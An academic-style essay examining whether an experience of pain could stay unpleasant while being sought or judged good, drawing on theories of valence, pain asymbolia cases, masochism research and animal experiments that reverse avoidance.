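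Kahane defends a version in which people do feel the dislike. He holds that the sensation of pain is neither good nor bad in itself, but that suffering, the state of having the sensation and disliking it, is bad because of what it is like. He cites a patient with a brain lesion who reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and who wanted to avoid it but could not describe it further. Kahane takes this unpleasantness to be the dislike itself.

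The desire theory gives the resistance thesis its simplest support. If the engineer turns a person's dislike of the heat into a desire for it, the heat becomes pleasant by definition, and the person has merely come to enjoy burns. But Heathwood's definition covers only a present desire about a present sensation. The engineer could leave the person's dislike of present burns intact and add an intrinsic desire for *future* ones. Such a person would go to the stove, hate the burn while it lasted, pull away, and start looking forward to the next one. Kahane similarly observes that a guaranteed dislike of present pain is compatible with complete indifference to past and future pain.

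The engineer could also make the person want the whole state of feeling the heat and disliking it. The heat would stay unpleasant because the person would still dislike it, but the person would want to suffer. This comes closer to the reversal thesis than the desire for future burns does, because the person wants the suffering while it lasts. It is much less clear whether this desire could outweigh the dislike without making the whole experience pleasant.

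Kahane thinks a wish for one's own pain to continue would be irrational, since the badness of suffering is a reason to want it to end. If pain is bad only because people want it to stop, as subjectivists about value hold, then the wish would compete with the dislike on equal terms. Both kinds of desire theory allow someone to dislike a burn and judge it good, but on Kahane's version the judgement would be mistaken.

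### Commands and evaluations

Imperative theorists think that an unpleasant experience contains a command. Carruthers describes two versions of this view. Martínez thinks the painfulness of a pain is the command "less of this!", where "this" is the sensory part of the pain. Barlassina and Hayward think the command is "less of me!", where "me" is the whole experience, including the command itself. On their view, a pleasant experience contains the command "more of me!". Klein is also an imperative theorist, but he applies the idea to the sensory part of pain and says he has no theory of painfulness. His account therefore doesn't cover whether an unpleasant experience could attract.

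The view that an unpleasant experience commands "less of me!" has the advantage of explaining how unpleasantness can motivate a person directly. A command to reduce an experience is already a push to act, so feeling bad needs no further step to lead to seeking relief. Carruthers objects that an unpleasant experience must also represent something, because valence reliably carries information about what is harmful or beneficial, which explains why brains came to use it in learning and decisions.

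If an engineer changes "less of me!" to "more of me!", the experience becomes pleasant, so the agent is no longer suffering. The engineer could instead leave the command alone and make the agent disobey it. A soldier who advances whenever an officer shouts "retreat" has still heard an order to retreat, because the order gets its meaning from a shared language. A signal in the brain has to get its meaning some other way. If it means whatever it now makes the agent do, then a signal that always leads the agent to seek more of the experience means "more of me!". If it means whatever it evolved to make the agent's ancestors do, then a rewired human could still receive the old command and defy it, but a species that had always sought such experiences could not. As with Lewis's theory, reversal would then be possible only for exceptions within a species.

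Even in an exceptional case, the agent may have little room to disobey the command. As Carruthers describes the theory, issuing the command already amounts to starting a search for a way to reduce the experience, so the engineer would have to reverse the search after it had begun. Changing the agent's judgement avoids this difficulty, because a command is not a belief, and the agent could obey it and still think the experience good.

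Evaluative theorists think that an unpleasant experience represents something as bad, much as a visual experience can represent something as round. Mitchell's *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?* examines Bain's version of this view. Bain holds that a person is in pain when an experience represents damage to their body, and that the pain is unpleasant when the experience also represents that damage as bad for them. Cutter and Tye hold a similar view. Carruthers extends the idea to valence in general, which he thinks represents how good or bad something is without requiring any concept of goodness or badness.

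He argues for this partly from how people and animals make decisions. People imagine the possible outcomes, respond positively or negatively to each, and generally choose the option with the best overall response unless it conflicts with their existing goals. When an outcome feels better than expected, the brain raises the value it attaches to similar outcomes. A system that works this way needs representations of value.

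Mitchell's objection starts from the fact that unpleasant pain is bad to have. Whatever its unpleasantness consists in must therefore be bad to have too. But a person's belief that damage to a tooth is bad for them also represents the damage as bad, and holding that belief isn't bad in itself, whereas having toothache is. Bain can reply that a pain is more like a perception than a belief. Mitchell doubts that this is enough, and it is fair to ask why perceiving something as bad should be bad when believing it to be bad isn't.

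An evaluative theory leaves more room for reversal than an imperative one. On Carruthers's view, valence motivates mainly through decisions, so an engineer could leave the representation of badness alone and change how the decision system uses it. The agent would resemble the four-outcome chooser that keeps its original values but picks the outcome it values least. The signal might then stop meaning "bad", but this worry is less pressing than it is for commands, because the signal would still carry information about damage however the agent used it.

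The agent could also judge its experience of the burn good. The experience would represent the damage to its hand as bad, while the judgement would be about the experience itself. Even if the experience and the judgement conflicted directly, that would be no stranger than still seeing two lines as unequal after measuring them and finding them equal.

Kinakin argues in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)* that at least two of these theories can't be combined. A philosopher who explains conscious experience by what it represents can't also hold that unpleasantness, along with its motivation and value, consists in a desire about the sensation. If so, that philosopher can't use the desire theory to rule out an agent whose experience represents damage as bad but who wants the experience anyway.

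### Badness as part of what pain is

Most philosophers treat the badness of pain as a further fact about it, whatever they think makes it unpleasant. In *Bad by Nature*, Massin instead defines a pain as an episode in a person's body that is bad for that person in a particular way. It is bad in itself, not because of its effects, and it is still bad even if something good outweighs it. This claim is stronger than saying that pains are always bad. Many philosophers think that knowledge is always good, as Massin notes, but hardly any would define knowledge by its goodness.

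Massin argues that the badness of a pain is the same as its painfulness, which is whatever feature makes it a pain. His premises are that typical experiences of pain present pains as they really are, and that they present pains as both painful and bad without presenting the badness as a separate feature.

Drescher would reject the first premise because, on his account, experiences of pain mislead everyone in the same way, and pain's apparent badness doesn't show what pain is. A felt-quality theorist could instead challenge the third premise, granting that pain "feels bad" but arguing that this describes a feeling and is no more a value judgment than "feels cold".

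Massin's definition doesn't mention what the person wants or does. He also distinguishes what is bad for a person from what that person thinks is bad, since a poison can be bad for someone who knows nothing about it. An agent could therefore seek a pain and judge it good, and it would still be a pain. The agent would be wrong to think the pain good in itself, but might be right to think it good overall if it had useful effects. The theory covers only pains and other disagreeable bodily sensations, such as nausea and itching, so grief and dread would need a separate account.

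### Inverted colour and inverted valence

Philosophers have imagined a similar reversal for colour. In the seventeenth century, John Locke suggested that a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another, and vice versa. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and neither could ever discover the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes a systematic version in which every hue swaps with its opposite on the colour circle, so that to one person ripe tomatoes look green and cucumbers look red.

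Many people find inverted colour vision easy to imagine, partly because a picture can show it. A photograph of a bowl of fruit with each colour swapped for its opposite shows roughly what the inverted person would see. Nothing comparable can show inverted valence. Someone who tries to imagine an attractive burn has to imagine the burn and the attraction together, and imagining the burn tends to bring some aversion with it.

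Colour inversion also leaves people's responses unchanged. The inverted person still stops at red lights and picks ripe tomatoes. People learn many of their responses to colours, such as stopping at red, and it seems a different colour could have prompted the same response. But babies cry in pain without being taught to. The reversal thesis requires the response itself to change, and the response seems much more closely tied to the experience with pain than with colour.

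Even for colour, inversion is harder than Locke supposed. Yellow is most vivid when light, while red and blue are most vivid when darker. People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. A person whose hues had swapped with their opposites would therefore fail to distinguish some shades that other people can, and a careful experimenter could detect this. The philosophers Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block reply that some possible creatures might have a more symmetrical range of colours, which would be enough to challenge functionalism. Others argue that every possible range must be asymmetrical.

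The good and bad sides of valence are not mirror images. They depend on largely separate brain networks, and Carruthers notes that they don't lie on a single scale around a midpoint, although people can weigh one against the other. This counts somewhat against Moen's single dimension too. It is also unclear what the opposite of the urge to protect an injury would be, so an engineer who wanted to reverse every effect of a burn would first have to decide what the reverse of each effect was.

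In one respect, though, a reversal of valence ought to be easier to investigate than inverted colour. Locke's two men behave alike, and the logical positivists used such cases as examples of claims that nobody could check, which they considered meaningless. A person rewired to seek burns would behave unlike everyone else, and could also compare new burns with remembered ones from before the rewiring. But Dennett's coffee tasters also had memories of earlier coffee to compare, and they still couldn't establish whether the taste had changed or only their judgment of it.

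There are two plausible explanations for why an attractive agony is hard to imagine. Such an agony may be impossible, as simple functionalism suggests. Or people may be unable to imagine it because their brains join agony to aversion, even if a different brain could produce it. Imagination is a poor way to choose between these explanations. Locke, relying on imagination, missed the asymmetries of colour, which became clear only when people measured them.

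The verdicts below assume that the rewiring has no side effects on the sensation of heat. Judgement is generally easier to reverse than motivation, because few of these theories treat a belief about value as part of an experience's unpleasantness.

| Theory | What makes the burn unpleasant | Could the person seek it while it stayed unpleasant? | Could the person judge it good while it stayed unpleasant? |
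|---|---|---|---|
| Simple functionalism | Its causes and effects in this person | No, if avoidance is central to its role | Yes |
| Functionalism relative to a species | The usual role of the same state in the species | Yes for an exception, no for a whole species | Yes |
| No feeling apart from reactions | The person's reactions as a whole | Unclear, since the experience would change | Unclear, for the same reason |
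| Felt quality | How it feels | Yes, unless the feeling compels avoidance | Yes |
| Desire | A present desire that the sensation not be occurring | Only by wanting future burns, or the whole state of disliking the heat | Yes |
| Felt dislike | A dislike that the person feels | Only through a further desire, which would be irrational | Yes, but mistakenly |
| Imperative | The command "less of me!" | Only by disobeying the command | Yes |
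| Evaluative | Representing the damage as bad | Yes | Yes |
| Badness by nature | The badness of the bodily episode itself | Yes | Yes, but mistakenly |

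## People who feel pain without minding it, or who seek it

A few people with brain damage say that an injury hurts but seem not to care. The psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described this condition, pain asymbolia, in 1928. It is very rare, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* gives a total of about 30 reported cases. One of Schilder and Stengel's patients laughed at a painful stimulus to the palm, exclaimed that it hurt, and stretched the hand further towards the examiner. At first sight, such a patient looks like the rewired agent of the reversal thesis.

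### What asymbolia patients did and said

The main case series, *Asymbolia for pain* (1988) by Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, describes six patients. Five had suffered strokes and the sixth had bleeding in the brain after an injury. The damage was on the left side in four patients and on the right in two, and in all six it included the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Berthier and colleagues suggested that the damage had cut connections between the sensory cortex and the limbic system, a group of regions involved in emotion. Insular damage doesn't always stop people from minding pain, though. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2016) describes someone who remained emotionally aware of pain despite extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain.

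In *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (2023), Griffith and Kind describe how Berthier's team tested the six patients. The examiners applied heat, pricked and pinched the skin, squeezed the calf muscles and Achilles tendons, and threatened the patients with slaps, punches and needles to the eyes. The patients flinched little or not at all. None of them complained or got angry, and some laughed. Five also ignored spoken threats. Yet their bodies still responded to the stimuli. Bain notes in *Pains that Don't Hurt* (2014) that their hearts beat faster and they sweated.

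The examiners also measured the electric current at which a stimulus began to hurt in three of the patients. It averaged 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 in five people without the condition. The gap between that current and the one they called intolerable was over 600 per cent greater in the patients than in the comparison group. The patients could apparently tell when a stimulus had become painful but saw little reason to stop it. Another of Stengel's patients, in a 1937 report, said of a painful stimulus that "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

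Griffith and Kind doubt that these patients were in pain at all. A woman in the 1928 report said that a prick on the hand hurt, but only after the examiner asked whether it did, and then wondered whether the pain was in her heart. Two of the ten patients in a later group remembered someone inflicting pain but said they hadn't felt it. Two patients in a 1948 report repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. Many asymbolia patients also have trouble understanding or producing language, so their answers are hard to interpret.

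Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, accept that the cases are rare and the reports ambiguous, but they think Griffith and Kind conclude too much from this. Some patients had no language disorder and did describe their experiences as pain. Those who never reported pain may have been misdiagnosed. This seems a fair defence of the better cases, but it doesn't help the reversal thesis, because that requires evidence from patients who found their pain unpleasant, and Berthier's six reported no unpleasantness.

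Bain cites reports that some asymbolia patients put their fingers in flames and that one woman pricked herself. Griffith and Kind wonder whether these patients' pain might contain a reversed command, to expose a body part to harm instead of protecting it. But asymbolia patients also did nothing when examiners came at them with hammers and knives, and one was almost run over because he didn't react to an approaching lorry's horn, though he recognised it. This looks more like indifference to danger than attraction to it. An examiner could have tested this by offering patients a choice between a painful stimulus and a harmless one, but none of the tests that Bain or Griffith and Kind describe did so.

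### Which link asymbolia breaks

The philosopher Nikola Grahek, whose book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* made asymbolia well known among philosophers, thought that patients with the condition had the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. According to Klein and Duval's *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (2023), he held that damage to the back of the insula stops the brain from combining a sensory signal with an emotional one. On this reading, a patient with a hand on a hot stove would feel the burn, but it wouldn't feel bad, so it would give the patient no reason to pull away.

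In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Colin Klein argues that this explanation is too narrow. The absence of unpleasantness might explain why a patient ignores a pinprick, but not why he ignores an oncoming lorry. Klein argues that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about the integrity of their bodies. He sees pain as a command to protect part of the body, and compares the patient to someone who hears a police officer shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" without realising that the officer means them.

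Bain takes Klein to be saying that the asymbolia patient's pain is just as unpleasant as anyone else's but fails to motivate. Asymbolia would then be direct evidence that an unpleasant experience need not repel the person who has it. Bain doubts this account because, if the pain is still unpleasant, it is puzzling that the patients deny that it is and don't even grimace. It is also unclear why not caring about one's body should make an awful feeling bearable, since someone who didn't mind losing a hand could still be desperate for the agony in it to stop.

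Bain combines the two accounts. He agrees with Klein that the patients ignore threats because they don't care about their bodies, and with Grahek that their pain isn't unpleasant. He connects these claims through his evaluative theory, on which a pain is unpleasant when it represents damage as bad. He argues that damage can strike people as bad in this way only if they care about what is damaged. Someone watching a rock fall towards a vase will feel afraid only if they care about the vase. Similarly, an asymbolia patient could feel that a burn was damaging their hand without the damage seeming bad.

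One difficulty is that an asymbolia patient still drank when thirsty, and so must have cared about their body in some way. Bain suggests that the brain damage might remove a person's concern about injury but leave their concern about the body's needs intact. This is possible, but little independent evidence supports it.

The patients' own statements support Grahek's and Bain's readings over Klein's, but they are weak evidence, as Bain recognises. The detailed case studies are few and old, and they include exceptions, such as a patient of Stengel's who grimaced. On any of the three readings, however, the patients lost a response and did not acquire the opposite one. If Grahek or Bain is right, asymbolia also poses no problem for Mørch and others who think the feeling of pain compels avoidance, since the unpleasant part of the feeling is missing.

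### Lobotomy, cingulotomy and morphine

Surgeons used to perform lobotomies, which cut connections in the frontal lobes, on some people with severe chronic pain. These patients often said that they still had the pain but no longer minded it. Bain points out that they still winced and pulled away when something new hurt them, which asymbolia patients generally didn't do. He thinks the operation probably made them less anxious about their chronic pain without making it less unpleasant. If so, lobotomy removed a further emotional reaction to the pain, but unpleasantness still motivated the patients.

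Cingulotomy is a more limited operation in which surgeons destroy small areas of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in the emotional side of pain. *The cingulum* (Kollenburg, Arnts and colleagues, 2024) reviews 24 studies of it. Some patients said afterwards that their pain was "not particularly bothersome". Of the 129 patients followed for at least a year, 99 had responded, which in most cases meant that their pain rating or use of pain medication had fallen by at least 30 per cent.

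A patient whose pain rating has dropped by a third may be less bothered simply because they feel less pain. Patients who took less medication but felt as much pain as before would be better evidence that the operation can stop people minding pain without reducing it. Kollenburg and colleagues also mention a theory that patients become less able to fixate on their pain and more easily distracted from it. Changes in affect were among the most common side effects, so the operation may sometimes dull a person's emotions in general.

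Before Grahek, philosophers' usual example of pain without suffering was morphine. Patients given a large dose often say that the pain is still there but no longer moves them. Duval and Klein note that the effect is brief and ethically difficult to study, and that the reports come from people who are "very, very high on morphine". Such a patient might mean that the pain is no longer unpleasant, or that it is still unpleasant but no longer seems important, and may not be able to say which.

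Duval and Klein think these messy cases still count as evidence because there are so many of them. They compare the cases with depersonalisation, a feeling of detachment from oneself that, by some estimates, as many as 70 per cent of people experience at least once. If asymbolia is an extreme form of this detachment, as Klein believes, then milder forms of indifference to pain may be fairly common. But people with these milder forms would still be indifferent to pain rather than wanting more of it, like a morphine patient who no longer minds the pain in a broken leg.

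### Pain made pleasant by relief

Healthy people can come to like a stimulus that normally hurts. Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013) demonstrated this in *The importance of context* with 16 volunteers in a brain scanner. They first found three temperatures for each volunteer, one that felt warm (39.4°C on average), one that was moderately painful (48.9°C) and one that was intensely painful (53.3°C). Each volunteer then had two sessions of 24 trials, with four seconds of heat on the forearm in each trial.

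In each trial of the control session, a screen announced a warm stimulus, but half the time an upward arrow replaced the message and the volunteer got moderately painful heat instead. In the relief session, the screen warned of intensely painful heat, but half the time a downward arrow appeared and the volunteer got the moderate heat instead. The moderate temperature was the same in both sessions, but it was the worse of the two outcomes in the control session and the better one in the relief session.

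| Average rating of the moderate heat | Control session | Relief session |
|---|---|---|
| What the sensation felt like (−5 very painful, +5 very pleasant) | −1.2 | +1.1 |
| Feeling about getting this outcome (−5 negative, +5 positive) | −0.8 | +2.3 |
| How painful it was, rated after the session | 5.3 | 3.4 |

In the relief session, the moderate heat also produced a smaller skin conductance response, which is a measure of sweating, and less activity in the insula and anterior cingulate. Activity increased in regions at the front of the brain that respond to rewards.

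In this experiment, relief reversed the link from sensation to unpleasantness, so the same heat that had felt slightly bad now felt slightly good. This doesn't support the reversal thesis, which requires the heat to keep feeling bad. The volunteers also reported that the heat hurt less. They weren't seeking it either, since the experimenters decided what they got.

Some volunteers may have felt something closer to what the thesis describes without the ratings showing it. A volunteer who found the heat unpleasant but was also delighted to have escaped something worse had to give a single rating between "very painful" and "very pleasant". Leknes and colleagues acknowledge that the scale couldn't register mixed feelings. But any volunteers who had them would have been like the runner whose legs ache during a wonderful race. They would have been delighted to avoid the intense heat, and the unpleasantness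 of the moderate heat would have contributed nothing to that delight.

Pain can also make a later experience better. *Gaining the Upper Hand?* (Vetterlein, Kirrinnis and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who had kept a hand in ice water for 90 seconds enjoyed a chocolate biscuit afterwards more than people whose water had been at room temperature. Someone who knew this might choose the ice water, but only to enjoy the biscuit more.

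### Chillies and masochism

People who eat hot chillies often want the burn as well as the flavour. Klein discusses such cases in *The Penumbral Theory of Masochistic Pleasure*, along with marathons, tattoos, deep-tissue massage and whipping. He argues that these experiences can be both painful and pleasant, and pleasant because they are painful. If he is right, people don't merely put up with the pain to get something else they enjoy.

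Even so, wanting a burn because it is painful is different from wanting it because it is unpleasant. According to the blog Conscious Entities, the philosopher Sascha Fink suggests that the burn of a chilli is painful but not unpleasant in the mouth of someone who eats chillies regularly, though it is unpleasant in a beginner's mouth or in anyone's eye. This would be another change in the link from sensation to unpleasantness, produced by practice and limited to one part of the body. The blog's author suspects that the burn in an experienced eater's mouth may just be too mild to be unpleasant. In either case, the eater isn't seeking a strongly unpleasant experience.

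Masochists are selective too. Moen points out that they like particular pains in particular settings, not pain in general. People who enjoy pain during sexual play find back pain or a broken limb as unpleasant as anyone else does, according to *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior* (BDSM covers bondage, dominance, submission and sadomasochism). The setting might change how the pain feels, or only what people are willing to endure.

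*Contextual modulation of pain in masochists* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers gave painful laser pulses to people with and without masochistic sexual preferences while scanning their brains. During the pulses, the participants looked at masochistic, neutral, positive or negative pictures. When the pictures were masochistic, the masochists reported much less intense and less unpleasant pain than the other group. With the other pictures, their perception of pain was normal.

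The same laser pulse felt less unpleasant in the setting that makes pain attractive to masochists, as a defender of the resistance thesis would predict. Looking at pictures in a scanner is a poor substitute for an encounter with a trusted partner, which would probably change the pain more.

In *Physical Pain as Pleasure*, Dunkley, Henshaw and colleagues (2020) review how pain might become pleasurable. They think several factors alter the pain, including sexual arousal, the body's own opioids, a sense of control, memories and the relationship between the partners. They also think the pain can bring on an altered state of consciousness similar to mindfulness meditation. Some of these factors could make pain less unpleasant. For example, in one study, sexual stimulation to the point of orgasm doubled women's pain thresholds. Others could supply a separate pleasure, or a reason to put up with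 the pain. The review is theoretical and doesn't establish how much each factor contributes.

Recent surveys suggest further motives. Vetterlein and colleagues questioned 617 people, 242 of whom had a sadomasochistic preference. In a subsample matched for age and sex, 47.2 per cent of those with the preference had chronic pain, compared with 29.4 per cent of the others. The researchers suggest that some people with chronic pain may use sadomasochism to cope with it. In *Pain for pain* (2025), Forer and Westlake surveyed 525 BDSM practitioners and found that those with chronic pain reported physical and mental benefits. These practitioners didn't seem to have taken up BDSM to manage their pain, but they gave mental health as a reason for continuing. A person who seeks pain for such benefits uses it as a means.

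Vetterlein and colleagues also asked about attitudes to pain, which come closer to evaluative judgement. People with a sadomasochistic preference were more likely to find pain fascinating or pleasurable, to see it as a challenge, and to accept it as part of life. They were less likely to think that nobody should have to face it. These opinions of pain are more favourable than most people's, but a challenge is usually worth taking on for the sake of meeting it, and people can accept something as part of life without thinking it good.

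### Whether anyone seeks the unpleasantness itself

The result most favourable to the reversal thesis comes from a study by Defrin and colleagues, summarised by Vetterlein and colleagues. People who engaged in masochism rated pain outside sexual play as no less unpleasant than other people did, but reported getting more pleasure from it. If both ratings were accurate, the pain was as unpleasant as usual but had also become attractive.

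The obvious explanation for the attraction is the pleasure that came with the pain. If the pleasure outweighed the unpleasantness, the experience as a whole wasn't suffering. Otherwise, the person may still have wanted the pain only for the pleasure. Vetterlein and colleagues call the finding ambiguous.

Bain also suggests that when a masochist's pain stays unpleasant, a stronger desire, perhaps for humiliation, outweighs the aversion to it. This may understate the role of the unpleasantness. Submitting to a whipping that didn't feel bad would hardly be submission, so the masochist may need the whipping to be unpleasant, just as the ascetic needs her penance to hurt. The unpleasantness would then be part of what the masochist values, rather than merely something to be tolerated for its sake. Still, the masochist values it only as part of the submission. A toothache is also unpleasant, and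 masochists go to the dentist to have it treated.

A defender of the reversal thesis could point out that selectiveness alone doesn't prove the masochist is after something other than unpleasantness. People often value things for their own sake only in certain settings. Someone may love singing but not want to sing at a funeral, and a masochist could likewise value unpleasantness in itself during a whipping but not during a toothache. But the imaging experiment gives a simpler explanation of the selectiveness, since the pain was less unpleasant in the masochistic setting.

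Some people injure themselves when they are in distress. According to Vetterlein and colleagues, research on self-injury has found that pain helps people regulate their emotions, both while it lasts and when it stops. The pain may be fully unpleasant, but they seek it because it relieves distress that they find harder to bear.

None of these people clearly sought an experience for its own sake while finding it fully unpleasant. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had looked directly for someone who did. They would need to ask for separate ratings of pleasantness and unpleasantness, as Defrin's team did, and then offer participants the arousal, relief or sense of submission without the pain. A defender of the resistance thesis would find it very hard to explain someone who still chose the pain while rating it as unpleasant as ever and not at all pleasant.

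## Animal experiments that turn avoidance into approach

Experimenters can switch chosen brain cells on or off in a mouse or rat and watch what the animal then seeks, which nobody could do with a masochist or a patient with asymbolia. Several laboratories have made animals approach things they normally avoid. But an animal can't rate pleasantness and unpleasantness separately, so its approach has at least three possible explanations. The stimulus may have stopped feeling bad, in which case the experimenters changed the link from sensation to unpleasantness. The animal may want something else that comes with the stimulus, such as food. Or the stimulus may feel just as bad as before but attract the animal anyway, in which case the experimenters changed the link from unpleasantness to motivation.

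Only the last of these would support the reversal thesis, and it would support only the half about motivation, since nobody knows how to find out whether a rat judges its pain to be good.

### Sweet and bitter tastes

In the most literal rewiring, which the review *Neuroscience of taste* describes, Lee and colleagues engineered mice so that the nerve fibres for sweetness connected to the tongue cells that detect bitter chemicals, and the fibres for bitterness connected to the cells that detect sweet ones. The mice preferred bitter solutions to sweet ones. A bitter chemical now sent their brains the signal that sugar normally sends, so it presumably tasted sweet. The rewiring changed how the chemicals tasted, so the mice were not seeking an unpleasant taste.

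Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*, intervened deeper in the brain. One patch of a mouse's taste cortex responds to sweet tastes and another to bitter ones. Both send connections to the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, but the sweet patch's go to the basolateral amygdala and most of the bitter patch's go to the central amygdala. Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, argue for a similar separation in the sense of smell.

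Wang's team used optogenetics, a technique in which a virus gives chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein so that a laser can make them fire. Each time a mouse licked a spout, the laser came on. When the laser activated the sweet connections, 24 mice licked plain water much more than usual. When it activated the bitter connections, 21 mice licked much less.

The researchers then tested the light against real tastes. Thirsty mice received water, an artificially sweetened solution and bitter quinine in random order. Light on the bitter connections made six mice lick the sweet solution less than water, and about as little as quinine. Light on the sweet connections made twelve mice lick quinine more than they did without it, but still far less than the sweet solution. Wang and colleagues found no reliable difference in licking between quinine with the light on and plain water (p = 0.11, meaning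 chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine).

The good taste became bad, but the bitter taste became only about as attractive as water. The paper describes both changes as reversals, though the second may be better described as a removal of the aversion. However, water was itself attractive to the mice, because they had gone a day without drinking.

Either way, the experiment probably changed the link from sensation to unpleasantness. When Wang and colleagues silenced the amygdala, mice lost most of their preference for sweet solutions and most of their aversion to bitter ones, but they could still tell the two apart. The researchers had trained eight mice to lick for water after a bitter taste and to hold back after a sweet one to avoid a puff of air. The mice did this as accurately with a silenced amygdala as with a working one.

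The mice in that test were using quinine as a signal for water, so their licking alone could be mistaken for a love of quinine. They used this signal even before the silencing, when quinine presumably still tasted foul.

### A craving for salt

No laser is needed to make rats seek something they used to avoid. In one experiment, a metal lever appeared just before the rats got a taste as salty as the Dead Sea, and they learned to be repelled by the lever. The experimenters then depleted the rats of sodium, a state laboratory rats almost never experience because their food contains plenty of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had only ever found such a salty taste disgusting.

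At that moment, the rats were pursuing a sign of something they had only known as awful but would now have found pleasant. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which uses salt appetite to test a mathematical account of "wanting", reports that sodium depletion strongly increases both the "wanting" and the "liking" of salt. Berridge gives other examples of the body's needs changing how pleasant something is, such as warmth feeling better to someone who is cold. The experiment therefore changed the link between sensation and unpleasantness, so a salt-starved rat doesn't suffer when it drinks brine.

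The timing is still surprising, because the rats wanted the lever before they could have discovered that salt now tasted good. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with an experiment in which thirsty rats could work for sugar water or food pellets. They strongly favoured the sugar water only if they had already tried it while thirsty, apparently because they had to learn from experience how satisfying it was. With salt, the brain seems to have recalculated the attraction without that experience.

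This gives some support to the idea that a separate mechanism connects feeling to motivation, since the rats approached even though all their memories of the taste were bad. But the mechanism was working as it should, because it drew the rats towards something their bodies needed and they were about to enjoy.

### Shocks that signal food or water

In the early twentieth century, researchers in Ivan Pavlov's laboratory in St Petersburg gave dogs electric shocks to the skin, each followed by food. The dogs came to salivate at the shock instead of struggling. Pavlov reported that their pulse and breathing did not change. Asymbolia patients' hearts still race during a painful stimulus, so the dogs' steady pulse suggests that the shock had lost much of its unpleasantness, and perhaps some of its painfulness.

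The psychologists Dearing and Dickinson tested this idea in rabbits in 1979. They first used a shock to signal water, then used the same shock to teach the rabbits to fear a new warning signal. The shock taught this fear less effectively than one that had never signalled water. As with Pavlov's dogs, the training most plausibly changed the link from sensation to unpleasantness. Any attraction the shock had gained came from the food or water that followed it.

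Roger Kelleher and William Morse described a stranger case in 1968. Their squirrel monkeys had learned to press a lever for food, and they kept pressing after the food stopped and the lever produced only electric shocks. The first press after each ten-minute interval brought a shock, and the monkeys pressed faster as the interval ran out, as if eager for it. But they mostly stopped during periods when every press produced a shock, which is when they should have pressed most if they wanted shocks for their own sake.

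The monkeys' training and the timing of the shocks explain their behaviour better than a taste for shocks does. Still, the experiment shows that an animal can repeatedly subject itself to something unpleasant for no obvious gain. That would mean the unpleasantness had partly stopped motivating the monkeys to avoid the shocks, though it evidently motivated them again as soon as the shocks became frequent.

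Age can also affect what an animal learns from a shock. *Wanting what hurts* mentions earlier research in which rat pups less than ten days old came to prefer a smell that experimenters had paired with shocks. By 21 days of age, pups always learned to avoid such a smell. However, nobody showed that the younger pups would have sought the shocks without the smell.

### Giving a memory the opposite valence

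A remembered place can also change from bad to good. In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014) gave male mice four electric shocks in a scented chamber and arranged for cells active as the memory formed to produce a light-sensitive protein. These cells were in the basolateral amygdala in some mice and, in others, in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that represents places and their surroundings.

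Two days later, the mice explored a box. Whenever a mouse entered one end, a light reactivated its labelled cells. Both groups avoided that end. The researchers then reactivated the same cells while each mouse spent 12 minutes with two females. In a final test in the box, mice with labelled hippocampal cells preferred the end with the light. Mice with labelled amygdala cells did not, and their fear was as strong as before.

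The mice in the first group also froze less and sniffed around more than untreated mice when the researchers returned them to the chamber where they had received the shocks. The procedure worked in reverse too. Mice that had first spent two hours with a female and later received shocks while the light reactivated their hippocampal cells came to avoid the light.

The hippocampal cells represented a place, and the researchers changed what the animal associated with that place. They did not make shocks attractive. Similarly, a child who burned a hand in the kitchen may come to love the kitchen again without coming to love burns. In terms of the four links, the experiment changed the learned valence of a signal, which comes before any unpleasantness the animal might feel.

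The amygdala result is more relevant because it suggests that some cells are dedicated to negative valence. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, describes two genetically distinct populations in the mouse basolateral amygdala, one for negative valence and one for positive, and reports that neither can readily be associated with the opposite outcome. A defender of the resistance thesis could cite this as evidence that reversing valence in a brain is harder than changing the sign of a number.

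It is weak evidence for any stronger claim. Twelve minutes with two females may be too mild a form of training, and a fixed arrangement in mice is evidence only about what "can" happen in the narrowest sense. An engineer could also leave these cells unchanged and reverse how other parts of the brain respond to their signals.

### Mice that stopped avoiding pain

In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018) looked for the cells that make pain unpleasant. They fixed miniature microscopes to the heads of nine mice and recorded activity in the basolateral amygdala while touching the animals' paws with hot water, cold liquids and pins. About 24 per cent of the active neurons belonged to a group that responded to such painful stimuli. Sugar water activated a largely different set.

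The researchers then used a genetic technique to silence the cells that pinpricks had activated. The mice still jerked their paws away from painful stimuli as readily as before, but they paid less attention to the paw afterwards and made less effort to escape. On a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other, untreated mice soon learned to avoid the ends, while treated mice went there more often and stayed longer. The silencing did not change the mice's anxiety on a raised maze or reduce their preference for sugar water.

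Silencing the cells also helped mice with nerve injuries, which find even mild cold aversive. Given a choice between a cold chamber and a neutral-temperature one, mice with silenced cells showed almost no preference. One of the researchers told Hopkin, a journalist for *Scientific American*, that the treated mice "didn't seem to care about the stimulus".

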